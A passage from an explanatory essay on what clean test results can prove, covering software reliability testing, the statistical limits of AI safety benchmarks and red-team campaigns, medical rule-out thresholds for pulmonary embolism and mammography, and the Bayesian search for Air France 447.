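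A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken what a clean result guarantees. In one of their examples, a system that can't be faultless passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound on its failure rate is about one in 21,000. If the assessors assign just a 0.35% probability to the tests being positively correlated, the bound rises to one in ten. These bounds are worst cases over all priors that fit the assessors' stated beliefs, so they show how little the evidence guarantees, not what a typical assessor should believe.

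Salako and Zhao also found that a record with a few failures can eventually support more confidence than one with none. If test results were perfectly correlated, every test would turn out like the first. A single failure among many successes rules this out, so the clean tests that follow count as evidence again. In their self-driving car example, confidence that the cars meet a target of one fatal event per 100 million miles can approach certainty after a few failures, but it eventually falls if the record stays clean.

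Failures can provide this reassurance, but each one greatly increases the number of miles needed, and consecutive failures increase it further. If the assessors were initially at least as confident that the tests were positively correlated as they were that the car met its design goal, a few isolated failures leave their worst-case confidence permanently at zero. A failure is useful because it proves that the tests can detect one, but testers can also prove this by planting a fault. The model is also limited by its assumptions that each result depends only on the one before, that the correlation never changes, and that nobody repairs the system during testing.

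### Failure rates too low to test

A few thousand demands could test whether the reactor software met its target. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli consider much stricter requirements. They write that designers of systems such as aircraft controls have usually aimed for a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for missions of one to ten hours. A probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight means an average of about ten billion hours between failures, so a single copy under test would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

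Butler and Finelli examine two ways around this. One is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the improvement as programmers remove bugs. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of these bugs alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

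The other approach is to have several teams write separate versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and do so independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found many more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Testers also can't establish independence at very low failure rates. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and anyone who took that as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. An AI developer who multiplies the miss rates of several monitors to get a combined rate is also assuming, without proof,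 that the monitors fail independently.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. A system that receives one input a month, and that testers can run ten times a second, would need only 16 days for the same test. So the difficulty depends on how often the system will run in use compared with how often testers can run it. A language model that answers a million requests a day and does harm in one of every 100,000 produces ten harmful answers a day, but it would give no harmful answers on a benchmark of 520 prompts 99.5% of the time.

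### What a clean benchmark can show

Kaur calculates where benchmarks of harmful prompts stop being informative, using what Kaur calls the evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which a single result can shift the odds of a fault when the number of trials is limited. A clean run is the strongest evidence of safety that a fixed set of prompts can provide. Kaur measures the strength of that evidence in bits, each of which halves the odds of a fault, and compares an unacceptable harm rate with half that rate, because the reduction most commonly claimed in safety reports is 50%.

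AdvBench, one of the two most widely cited sets of adversarial prompts, has 520 of them. If the unacceptable rate is 1%, a model at that rate would be expected to give about five harmful answers, so a clean run provides 3.8 bits of evidence. That divides the odds by about 14 and lowers a prior of 10% to 0.8%. If the unacceptable rate is 0.01%, the expected number is only 0.05, so a clean run is very likely whichever rate is true. It provides 0.04 bits and lowers the same prior to 9.8%.

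For the same reason, a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. With 520 prompts, this is true when the unacceptable rate is set above about 0.13%. If that rate is set at 1%, one harmful answer in 520 even favours the lower rate, because a 1% rate would probably have produced several.

Kaur's "claims ladder" lists how many clean prompts a developer needs for each kind of claim.

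| Claim | Unacceptable rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of the unacceptable rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with the unacceptable rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

In the reactor test, 4,602 clean results ruled out a failure rate of one in 1,000 at 99% confidence. Here the same number supports a weaker claim, making a rate of one in 1,000 only ten times less likely relative to one in 2,000. A model with the lower rate would usually produce some harmful answers in a run of that length too, so a clean run counts against both rates. The choice of comparison therefore affects how strong a result looks, as it did in Wald's test.

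The lowest claim on the ladder is an upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs, calculated with the rule of three. Any number of clean prompts supports such a bound, and for 520 prompts it is 0.57%, or one in 174. Kaur recommends that a developer with only this much evidence about a rare harm state the bound instead of reporting that no harmful outputs were observed.

Kaur assumes that a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 prompts. A clean benchmark of that size can't even halve the odds if the unacceptable rate is below about one in 72,000, and it can't reduce them tenfold if the rate is below about one in 22,000. Running ten million prompts would move the one-in-72,000 boundary to about one in 7 million, but only if the prompts were still roughly independent. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the boundary, because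 nobody has reliable figures for how often models provide such help.

Kaur then compares eight published test suites with these requirements. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed for a 95% chance of detecting a harm rate of 1%. The largest has 2,100, fewer than the 2,995 needed for the same chance of detecting a rate of 0.1%. A model with that harm rate would complete AdvBench without a harmful answer 59% of the time.

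The suites do worse at comparing two models. If one model does harm in 1% of cases and another in 0.5%, a suite's chance of detecting the difference ranges from 15% to 59%, depending on the suite. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts per model. These figures are weak evidence about the suites' quality, because Kaur used only their size and assumed the harm rates. Of the eight suites, XSTest measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

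### Fewer trials than prompts

Red-teamers can run a campaign, adapting each attempt to the model's last answer, instead of using a fixed list of prompts. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, as in Kaur's earlier example, a failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine (3.17 bits of evidence). A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide the same evidence for a harm rate of 0.1%. Two failed campaigns divide the odds by 81, and three by 729.

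The attack success rate, which red-teamers usually report, doesn't measure this strength. If campaigns have the same 90% success rate against unsafe models but an 85% rate against acceptable ones, five unsuccessful campaigns in a row provide only 2.92 bits of evidence that a model is acceptable. Kaur's rates are illustrative rather than measured, and the rate for acceptable models is especially hard to estimate because someone must first establish which models are acceptable. An upper limit on that rate would still give a lower limit on the strength of the evidence.

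A campaign still counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because all of them may fail for the same reason, such as the red-teamer's mistaken idea of the model's weaknesses. Benchmark prompts can be related too, since their writers often produce many variants from one template. A model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. To correct for this, statisticians divide the number of prompts by the design effect,

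1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers to prompts from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones. The 3.8 bits at a harm rate of 1% shrink to about 1.1, so the odds fall by a factor of about 2 instead of 14. Kaur notes that this is an approximation and that a full model of the correlation would be better, but either method makes a clean run less informative.

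A measured harm rate can depend on whether prompts or responses are counted. In Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts, for a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response is the one that matters to them, and it can't be calculated from the published figures. In a preliminary review of nine public reports on leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator, and no description of how the trials depended on one another.

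Even a large set of independent prompts would differ from the reactor test, where the parties agreed that the simulated demands were representative of real ones. When Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is partly because most users have no harmful intent, and the benchmarks may be much closer to what real attackers write. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle the question. Without one, a clean result limits the harm rate only for prompts like those in the benchmark, not for real use.

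Kaur's boundary also depends on how answers are scored. A stricter judge that flags borderline answers raises the measured harm rate and can make a rare harm testable by a benchmark again, provided that borderline answers are a sign of the danger. Kaur leaves open whether better adaptive attacks could make rare harms testable with far fewer trials. For a harm that may lie below the boundary, evaluators should state that clean results from any feasible number of trials cannot certify its absence, and name the other evidence that supports the safety claim.

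## Medical tests: when a patient is cleared and when to screen again

Doctors have to decide when the remaining probability of a disease is low enough to stop testing, and medical researchers have worked out how to calculate that threshold from the harm each kind of mistake does.

### A threshold from two costs

Suppose a doctor has no more tests to run and must either treat a patient or send them home. UCSF's *Dichotomous tests* (2018), a textbook chapter on diagnosis, weighs two costs:

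- C, the cost of treating someone who does not have the disease
- B, the cost of failing to treat someone who does.

Both can include pain, side effects and lost time as well as money, as long as they are in the same unit. If the probability of disease is P, sending the patient home has an expected cost of P × B, and treating has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C. These are equal when

P ÷ (1 − P) = C ÷ B.

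The doctor should therefore stop investigating if the odds of disease are below the harm of needless treatment (C) divided by the harm of a miss (B). Expressed as a probability, this threshold is C ÷ (C + B). A threshold of 5% means a miss is 19 times as bad as needless treatment, and a threshold of 3% means it is about 32 times as bad.

B includes only the harm that treatment would have prevented. In an example from *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, an undetected disease causes 95 units of harm, a detected one still causes 15, and an unneeded intervention causes 5. Missing the disease is therefore 80 units worse than detecting it, so the threshold odds are 5 to 80, or a probability of 5.9%.

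### When another test is worth running

Usually the doctor could also run another test. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added this option. Call the cost of the test T, including any discomfort and complications. A doctor who runs the test and follows its result then has an expected cost of

P × miss rate × B + (1 − P) × false-alarm rate × C + T.

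Setting this equal to P × B, the cost of sending the patient home untested, gives the testing threshold:

P ÷ (1 − P) = (false-alarm rate × C + T) ÷ (sensitivity × B − T).

The numerator is the average loss from testing someone without the disease, which equals the loss from the test plus the chance of a false alarm times the loss from needless treatment. The denominator is the average gain from testing someone who has the disease, which equals the chance of finding it times the benefit of treating it, minus the loss from the test. Below this threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. A similar calculation gives a higher threshold, above which the doctor should treat without testing, because the disease would be likely enough to treat even after a clean result.

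UCSF gives the example of a $10 bedside flu test with a sensitivity of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Treating a real case is worth $100, and needless treatment costs $60. The test is worth running when the patient's probability of flu is between 17% and 57%. The lower threshold comes from odds of (0.05 × 60 + 10) ÷ (0.75 × 100 − 10) = 13 ÷ 65, or 1 to 5. Without a test, the doctor would treat anyone above 37.5%. Even a perfect $10 test would not be worth running below 10%, because the doctor would have to spend more than $100 on tests to find one case worth $100.

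After a clean result, the doctor should compare the remaining probability of disease with the testing threshold of the next available test. A cheap, safe and accurate test may be worth running even when the probability is so low that a risky scan would do more harm than good.

Doctors rarely calculate these thresholds, and the ones they use can be very different from the calculated ones. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five studies of when doctors start treatment for tuberculosis. The threshold calculated from the harms of the disease and the drugs was about 2–3%, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20–50%. One possible reason is that doctors feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they fail to prevent. In a study from Rwanda, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from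 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the 52.5% that participants gave intuitively. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) suggests that the model often disagrees with practice partly because it ignores such differences in values. UCSF doesn't expect doctors to use the formulas at the bedside, since it is usually hard to put all the harms and expenses in one unit. The formulas still show which harms and expenses someone has to justify when choosing a threshold, whether for a patient or for the release of an AI model.

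### Estimating the risk before the blood test

Medical researchers have extensively studied stopping rules for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. It can kill quickly, but its symptoms, such as breathlessness and chest pain, usually have other causes. Doctors can look for a clot with a CT scan of these arteries, which involves radiation and an injected dye. They can first measure D-dimer, a fragment that enters the blood when clots break down. A low level is a clean result, but a high level is weak evidence of a clot because many other conditions also raise it.

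The investigation starts with an estimate of the patient's risk. With the widely used Wells score, a doctor adds 3 points for signs of a clot in the leg, 1.5 for a heart rate above 100, 1 for coughing up blood, and so on. The score also includes the doctor's own judgement, adding 3 points if they think an embolism is the most likely diagnosis. In *Excluding PE at the bedside without diagnostic imaging*, Wells and colleagues (2001) tried this approach with 930 patients in four Canadian hospitals. Doctors estimated the risk, then measured D-dimer. They cleared only patients with both a low risk and a negative D-dimer, and sent everyone else for a lung scan.

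For some patients, even the blood test isn't worth running. *Clinical criteria to prevent unnecessary diagnostic testing in emergency department patients* (Kline and colleagues, 2004) used Pauker and Kassirer's method to estimate a testing threshold of 1.8%. A calculation with invented losses gives a similar threshold for a CT scan. Suppose a missed clot counts as a loss of 100 units, needless treatment as 10 and the scan as 1, and the scan has a sensitivity of 88.9% and a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. The threshold odds are then 1.54 ÷ 87.9, or about 1 to 57, which is a probability of 1.7%. The example shows how a threshold can be this low even though the test has real drawbacks.

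Kline and colleagues then looked for patients who were already below the threshold. Their Pulmonary Embolism Rule-out Criteria, or PERC, clear a patient who is under 50, has a pulse below 100 and blood oxygen above 94%, and has none of five warning signs:

- swelling in one leg
- coughing up blood
- recent injury or surgery
- an earlier clot
- hormone use.

In a test of the rule on 1,427 low-risk patients, 8% had a clot. Among those who met all eight criteria, 1.4% had one. This is below the threshold, although the 95% confidence interval extends to 3.0%.

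PERC had a sensitivity of 96% in this group but a specificity of only 27%, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.04 ÷ 0.27, or 0.15. This brings a patient's risk below 1.8% if it was at most about 11% before the test. The rule is therefore only for patients whom a doctor already considers low-risk.

### The same blood test at different risks

Roy, Friou and colleagues (2021), in *Derivation and Validation of a 4-Level Clinical Pretest Probability Score*, set the limits of their risk groups so that a cleared patient's remaining probability of disease would be below 2%. They took the likelihood ratios for a negative D-dimer from earlier studies. With a cut-off of 1,000 nanograms per millilitre, the ratio is 0.08, so a negative result can clear patients with a prior probability of up to 20%. With a stricter cut-off, 500 for patients under 50 and ten times the patient's age for older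 ones, the ratio is 0.01 and the limit is 65%. Above 65%, only a scan can clear a patient.

The table applies both ratios to the share of patients who had a clot in each of their four risk groups.

| Risk group | Had a clot | Probability after D-dimer below 1,000 | Probability after D-dimer below the stricter cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1.1% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Low | 6.2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
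| Moderate | 31.3% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| High | 73.6% | 18% | 2.7% |

The same D-dimer result of 450 leaves a low-risk patient with a probability of disease of about one in 1,500 and a high-risk patient with about one in 37. In the very low-risk group, the probability is below 2% without any test, so a doctor can stop before taking blood.

Results from high-risk patients cast doubt on this calculation's assumption that the test works equally well in every risk group. Akhter, Kline and colleagues (2018), in *Ruling out Pulmonary Embolism in Patients with High Pretest Probability*, studied 257 emergency patients with Wells scores above 6, of whom 37.4% had a clot. To lower such a patient's probability of a clot to 1.8%, a clean result would need a likelihood ratio of about 0.03. They took the CT scan's accuracy from a meta-analysis (the 88.9% sensitivity and 5.4% false-alarm rate used above), which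 gives a ratio of only 0.12, so a negative scan would leave a 6.5% probability of a clot.

The actual figure was higher. Of 130 high-risk patients with a negative scan, 16 (12.3%) had a clot. In 11 of them, doctors found a clot in a deep vein outside the lungs, which a scan of the lung arteries cannot show. Repeating the scan in these patients would probably have given another clean result.

The American College of Emergency Physicians recommended two negative tests before clearing a high-risk patient. Akhter and colleagues found 16 patients with both a negative scan and a negative D-dimer, and two of them had a clot. If the two tests missed clots independently, even a likelihood ratio of 0.08 for the negative D-dimer would have reduced the probability of a clot from 12.3% to 1.1%. The chance that two or more of the 16 patients had a clot would then have been about one in 75. The tests therefore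 probably tend to miss the same patients, perhaps because a small clot is hard to see and also releases little D-dimer. But with only 16 patients, the 95% interval for the share with a clot runs from 2.2% to 40%.

### How researchers count missed clots

Researchers follow cleared patients, usually for three months, because they can't directly check every one for a clot. They call the share who turn out to have a clot the failure rate. This is the probability of a clot after a clean result. It differs from the miss rate, which is the share of patients with clots whom the test clears.

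The failure rate among cleared patients can be much lower than the share of cases missed. *Simplified diagnostic management of suspected pulmonary embolism (the YEARS study)*, by van der Hulle, Cheung and colleagues (2017), reports on 2,946 Dutch patients whom doctors cleared and left untreated. Within three months, 18 of them had a clot, a failure rate of 0.61%. Doctors had found 456 clots at the first visit, so the process missed 18 of 474, or 3.8%. UCSF warns that doctors confuse the two rates. If a urine test detects 80% of infections, they may conclude that a child with a clean result still has a 20% chance of infection. If the test's specificity is 85%, the true figure is 13.5% for a baby whose chance before the test was 40%, and 0.4% for one whose chance was 2%.

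YEARS followed 3,465 patients at several hospitals, without a control group. Doctors asked only whether the patient had signs of a clot in the leg, whether the patient was coughing up blood, and whether an embolism was the most likely diagnosis. If all three answers were no, a D-dimer below 1,000 cleared the patient. If any answer was yes, the cut-off was 500. Patients above their cut-off had a scan. Under this rule, 48% of patients avoided a scan, compared with 34% under the older rule. The 95% interval for the failure rate was 0.36% to 0.96%, and six of the 18 clots were fatal.

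According to MDedge, the failure rate was 0.43% among patients cleared without a scan and 0.84% among those cleared by one. More of the scanned patients still had a clot after a clean result because they were at higher risk to begin with, not because the scan is the worse test.

The randomised trial PROPER tested PERC in 1,916 low-risk patients at 14 French emergency departments (Freund and colleagues, 2018, *Effect of the Pulmonary Embolism Rule-Out Criteria on Subsequent Thromboembolic Events*). Each department used PERC in one period and usual care in another, in random order. Freund and colleagues decided in advance to accept PERC if its failure rate was at most 1.5 percentage points higher than with usual care. Abdallah, a hospital doctor who summarised the trial, gives failure rates of 0.1% with PERC and 0% with usual care. Doctors found clots in only 2.7% of the usual-care group (26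 of 954 patients), so the trial supports the rule for patients who were already close to the testing threshold.

Following patients is an imperfect way to count missed clots. A clot that appears after two months may be new, in which case the original result was correct. *Ruling out Pulmonary Embolism in Patients with (Suspected) COVID-19* raises this problem for COVID-19, which itself causes clots. A clot that never causes symptoms isn't counted, which makes the test look more sensitive than it is, though missing such a clot may not matter much to the patient.

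### The failure rate that doctors accept

Bannelier (2025) gives the usual standard, which is that a strategy is safe if its failure rate is below 2%. The International Society on Thrombosis and Haemostasis uses a slightly more precise limit, in per cent:

1.82 + 0.00528 × percentage of patients with a clot.

The upper end of the 95% interval must be below this limit, so a small study can't pass just by finding no failures. Bannelier's study had 70 patients with a D-dimer below the age-adjusted cut-off, and none turned out to have a clot. But the interval extended to 6.5%, and the probability that the true failure rate was below 2% was only 76%. By the rule of three, it takes about 160 patients with no failures to rule out a failure rate of 1.9% or higher.

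Kline and colleagues calculated a limit of 1.8% from costs. Akhter and colleagues cite another calculation that gave 1.4%, and note that both figures are close to the failure rate of catheter angiography, an older and more invasive way of imaging the lung arteries. A new strategy therefore has to be about as safe as a test that doctors already trusted.

A low average failure rate can hide a group of patients who should have had another test. Pauker and Kassirer's threshold applies to each patient's own risk, whereas the accepted failure rate is an average over many patients, most of whom were never in much danger. High-risk patients barely affect that average because they are few. Healio's *Diagnostic strategy for pulmonary embolism could reduce use of CT* (2019) describes a Canadian-led study of 2,017 patients, of whom only 2.3% were at high risk.

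Patients cleared only because a rule has a higher cut-off are another such group. *YEARS clinical decision rule for diagnosing pulmonary embolism* tested the YEARS rule in primary care. The rule cleared 603 patients, three of whom had a clot within three months, a failure rate of 0.5%. All three were among the 134 patients with a D-dimer between 500 and 1,000, a failure rate of 2.2% for that group. With only three clots, the confidence interval for the group is wide, from 0.6% to 6.9%.

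Data from Roy and colleagues support the same conclusion. They applied several strategies retrospectively to two groups totaling about 3,100 patients. The last column of the table below shows how many extra clots each strategy missed per scan avoided, compared with the standard approach.

| Strategy | Scans | Clots missed | Extra clots missed per 100 scans saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, D-dimer cut-off of 500 | 1,853 | 4 | – |
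| Cut-off that rises with age | 1,604 | 5 | 0.4 |
| YEARS | 1,467 | 20 | 4.1 |
| Four-level score by Roy and colleagues | 1,212 | 25 | 3.3 |

All four strategies missed clots in less than 1% of patients overall. But only the age-adjusted cut-off saved scans that were clearly not worth doing at a threshold of 1.8%. For the other two, the patients spared a scan had clots at about twice the threshold rate. This comparison is probably too harsh, because it counts clots found by scanning at the time, some of which might never have caused symptoms. Still, anyone judging a stopping rule by its average failure rate should also check the rate among the patients whom only that rule would have cleared.

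### Why a clean mammogram has an expiry date

Screening for breast cancer differs from ruling out a clot because the women have no symptoms and will be tested again. By UCSF's figures, about 28 in 10,000 women in their forties who have never had a mammogram have invasive breast cancer. With a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 93%, mammography finds 21 of these cancers and misses seven, so a clean result lowers a woman's probability of having invasive breast cancer from 0.28% to 0.075%.

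A woman with a clean mammogram is 99.925% likely to be free of breast cancer, mostly because few of the women screened have it. UCSF points out that someone who called every mammogram clean without looking at it would be right 99.72% of the time.

The probability also starts to rise again right after the test, because new tumours can develop. Suppose new detectable tumours appear in 0.1% of women a year, and another mammogram is worth doing once the probability reaches 0.275%. Ignoring tumours that cause symptoms between mammograms, a woman who starts at 0.075% reaches the threshold after two years. A woman with twice the risk starts at 0.15%, gains 0.2 percentage points a year and reaches it in less than eight months. These rates are invented, but screening programmes follow the same logic. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, Sweden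 invites women every one and a half to two years, and those at higher risk every year.

The right interval also depends on how long a tumour is detectable before it causes symptoms. If this period is three years and screening takes place every two years, every tumour will be detectable at at least one screening, and half will be detectable at two. With a miss rate of 25% and independent misses, about 16% of these tumours will be missed at every screening before they cause symptoms. If fast-growing tumours are detectable for only six months, 75% of them will become detectable and cause symptoms between screenings, so even a perfect mammogram would not find them in time. Annual screening would reduce that share to 50% but double the number of mammograms.

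An interval cancer is one diagnosed between screenings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) also includes cancers diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some interval cancers were visible on the mammogram, but the radiologist missed them. Others were too small to see or did not exist yet. A more accurate reading helps only with the visible ones. Finding the rest requires screening the woman again sooner or using a different kind of test.

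### A trial of AI-supported screening

Gommers and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI system sorted mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious areas. AI support reduced the radiologists' workload.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
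| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the 12% difference in interval cancers was not, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial's main purpose was to test whether AI support would increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and it ruled out an increase that large. It did not show that AI support prevents interval cancers. There were fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75 against 89) and fewer larger ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these figures only as descriptive.

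The rise in sensitivity is also harder to interpret than it looks. Sensitivity here is the share of known cancers, meaning those found at screening plus interval cancers, that screening found. The published rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers with AI, compared with 262 and 93 without it. Screening with AI therefore found roughly 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Since the women were assigned at random, the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers at the start.

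Chance may explain part of this gap. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening or later, in which case AI support gave those women an earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused symptoms. Doctors call detecting such a cancer overdiagnosis, and it raises the measured sensitivity as much as finding a dangerous tumour does. Comparing the number of cancers in both groups over later screening rounds would help distinguish these explanations.

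### The harm of testing further

When few patients have a disease, false alarms quickly outnumber real cases, and each one means worry and further tests. Continued testing may therefore not be the safest choice, even if missing a cancer or a clot is much worse than a false alarm. In UCSF's example of 10,000 women in their forties, mammography finds 21 cancers and raises 698 false alarms. If false alarms were independent, a woman without cancer would have about a 52% chance of at least one in ten screenings at a specificity of 93%, and a 14% chance at the Swedish trial's 98.5%.

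CT scans for lung clots have the same problem. Suppose doctors scan 1,000 patients who each have a 1.8% risk of a clot. With the accuracy figures that Akhter and colleagues use, the scans find 16 of the 18 clots and give 53 false positives, so more than three-quarters of the patients with a positive scan have no clot. Dachs reports in *AFP Journal Club* that 42% of positive scans in low-risk patients were false in PIOPED II, a large American study. Patients with false positives may then take drugs that prevent clotting but can cause serious bleeding.

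The scan can do harm even when its result is correct. *MOdified DIagnostic strateGy to safely ruLe-out pulmonary embolism In the emergency depArtment*, the protocol of a French trial, lists allergic reactions, kidney failure and later tumours among the scan's risks. Scans also find unrelated abnormalities, which lead to more scans.

UCSF criticises the habit of always following a negative test with a more sensitive one. If a doctor will order the second test whatever the first one shows, there is no reason to run the first. When a clean urine test leaves a baby with a 0.4% chance of infection, doctors would need to run laboratory cultures on about 250 such babies to find one infection.

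More sensitive tests can also change how much harm a missed diagnosis does. Raja, Greenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of Patients With Suspected Acute Pulmonary Embolism*, report that doctors have diagnosed many more embolisms since CT scans became common, while deaths have changed little or not at all. Many of the additional clots may be less severe. If so, missing one does less harm than missing the kind doctors used to find, which makes B smaller and raises the testing threshold. A doctor who uses a more sensitive scan but keeps the old threshold will then test and treat too many people.

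## The search for Air France 447

Doctors can take a test's error rates from studies of earlier patients, but people searching the sea for a lost aircraft usually have to estimate their equipment's error rates, because every crash is different and they have rarely tested the equipment on a similar wreck. The search for Air France Flight 447 depended heavily on that estimate. The Airbus A330 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Searchers took almost two years to find the wreck, although an underwater microphone had passed about 2 km from it three weeks after the crash.

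### Two years of failed searches

The aircraft sent its position by satellite every ten minutes. Investigators used the last position and the time of the last message to work out that it had hit the water within 40 nautical miles (74 km) of that position, in a circle of more than 17,000 km². *Sea Search Operations* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, reports that search crews found the first floating debris only on 6 June, after it had drifted for five days in poorly understood currents.

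Each of the two flight recorders carried a beacon designed to emit a sound signal for at least 30 days under water. From 10 June to 10 July, two ships towed US Navy hydrophones (underwater microphones) deep below the surface, and a French nuclear submarine also listened. Together they covered about 22,000 km² and heard no beacon. BEA then rated the reliability of the towed hydrophones' coverage as very good everywhere, assuming that the beacons worked.

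Once the beacons' batteries had presumably run out, the BEA switched to sonar, which makes an image of the seabed from echoes and doesn't need a working beacon. In August 2009, a towed sonar covered 1,230 km² south of the last known position, where the hydrophones had not searched, and found nothing.

For the next attempt, oceanographers calculated backwards from where crews had recovered bodies and debris. They marked out a rectangle north and west of the last known position and gave it a 95% probability of containing the wreck. In April and May 2010, ships searched about 6,300 km² there and in neighbouring areas, at a cost of €12 million. During this search, the French Navy announced that it had found possible beacon signals in the submarine's recordings from the year before. The one ship still searching spent six days in the area where the signals seemed to come from, but they were false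 alarms, and the area was 40 nautical miles from the wreck. BEA later noted that nobody had tested the submarine's equipment on beacon signals before sending it out.

In July 2010, BEA asked the company Metron to combine all the evidence, including the failed searches, into a probability map. BEA published the result on 20 January 2011. On 25 March, underwater vehicles with sonar began searching from the centre of the circle. After about a week, they recorded a field of echoes 600 m long and 200 m wide, and on 3 April photographs confirmed that the echoes came from the aircraft. The wreck lay 3,900 m down and only 6.5 nautical miles (12 km) from the last known position, in an area that the hydrophones had covered on 22 and 23 June 2009.

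### The rule for a failed search

*Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how Metron's analysts used Bayesian search theory. Planners divide the search area into cells and give each cell a probability of containing the target. They also estimate how the chance of detection in each cell grows with the hours spent there. They then divide the available hours to maximize the overall probability of finding the target. If the search fails, they update the probabilities and plan again. Searchers had already used the method to look for the submarine USS *Scorpion*, and the US Coast Guard uses it every day to look for people and boats lost at sea.

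Suppose the wreck is in a certain area with probability p, and a search of that area would detect it with probability q. If the search finds nothing, the new probability is

p(1 − q) ÷ (1 − pq).

The numerator is the probability that the wreck is in the searched area and the search missed it. The denominator is the probability that the search finds nothing, wherever the wreck is. For p = 50% and q = 90%, the result is 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or 9%, and the rest of the probability moves to unsearched places. This is Bayes' rule for a clean result, assuming no false alarms, which is reasonable when a camera can check every suspicious echo.

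If the ships had covered the whole rectangle in 2010 with a 90% chance of detecting the wreck, finding nothing would have lowered a prior of 95% only to 66%, and under the rule the best plan might have been to search the rectangle again. But BEA had good reason to trust the sonar, so the failed search was mainly a reason to doubt the 95%. That figure depended on knowing the currents. In June 2010, the French Navy dropped nine buoys in the area to measure them, and the paths of the eight that worked showed how hard the drift was to predict. BEA concluded that any result from calculating the drift backward needs caution.

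### Allowing for a dead beacon

The value of q must also account for the chance that the detector could not work at all. Suppose that chance is 30%, because the crash may have destroyed the beacon. The search finds a wreck in the area only if the beacon works (70%) and the hydrophone picks it up (90%), so the effective q is 63%. After a failed search, the probability that the wreck is in the area falls from 50% to 27%, instead of to 9%.

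Going over the area again would do little to make up for this, because a dead beacon is silent on every pass. The chance of missing the wreck twice is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1², or 30.7%, which leaves a 23.5% probability that the wreck is there. Further passes can't bring that below 23.1%. Searchers who treated the passes as independent would multiply the miss rates (0.37 × 0.37 = 14%) and wrongly put the probability at 12% after the second pass and 5% after the third.

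Hearing nothing also raises the probability that the beacon is dead, from 30% to 44% in the example. Suppose searchers then scan the other half of the area with sonar, which detects a wreck 90% of the time whether or not the beacon works. If they again find nothing, the wreck is probably in the half where they first listened, and the beacon is probably dead.

| | Wreck in the half covered by hydrophones | Wreck in the other half | Beacon dead |
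|---|---|---|---|
| Before any search | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| After the hydrophones hear nothing | 27% | 73% | 44% |
| After sonar finds nothing in the other half | 79% | 21% | 70% |

A team that had ruled out the first half of the search area would then search the second half again, even though the wreck is probably not there.

### How the 2011 analysis weighted the failures

Stone and colleagues began with three estimates of where the aircraft might have come down. They gave a weight of 35% to a uniform distribution over the whole circle and 35% to a distribution based on nine earlier accidents in which crews lost control at cruising altitude. All nine aircraft had hit the ground or water within 20 nautical miles of where the emergency began. They gave the remaining 30% to the backward drift calculation because the currents were so uncertain. They then drew 75,000 possible locations from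 this mixture and reduced each location's weight according to how likely the failed searches would have been to find a wreck there.

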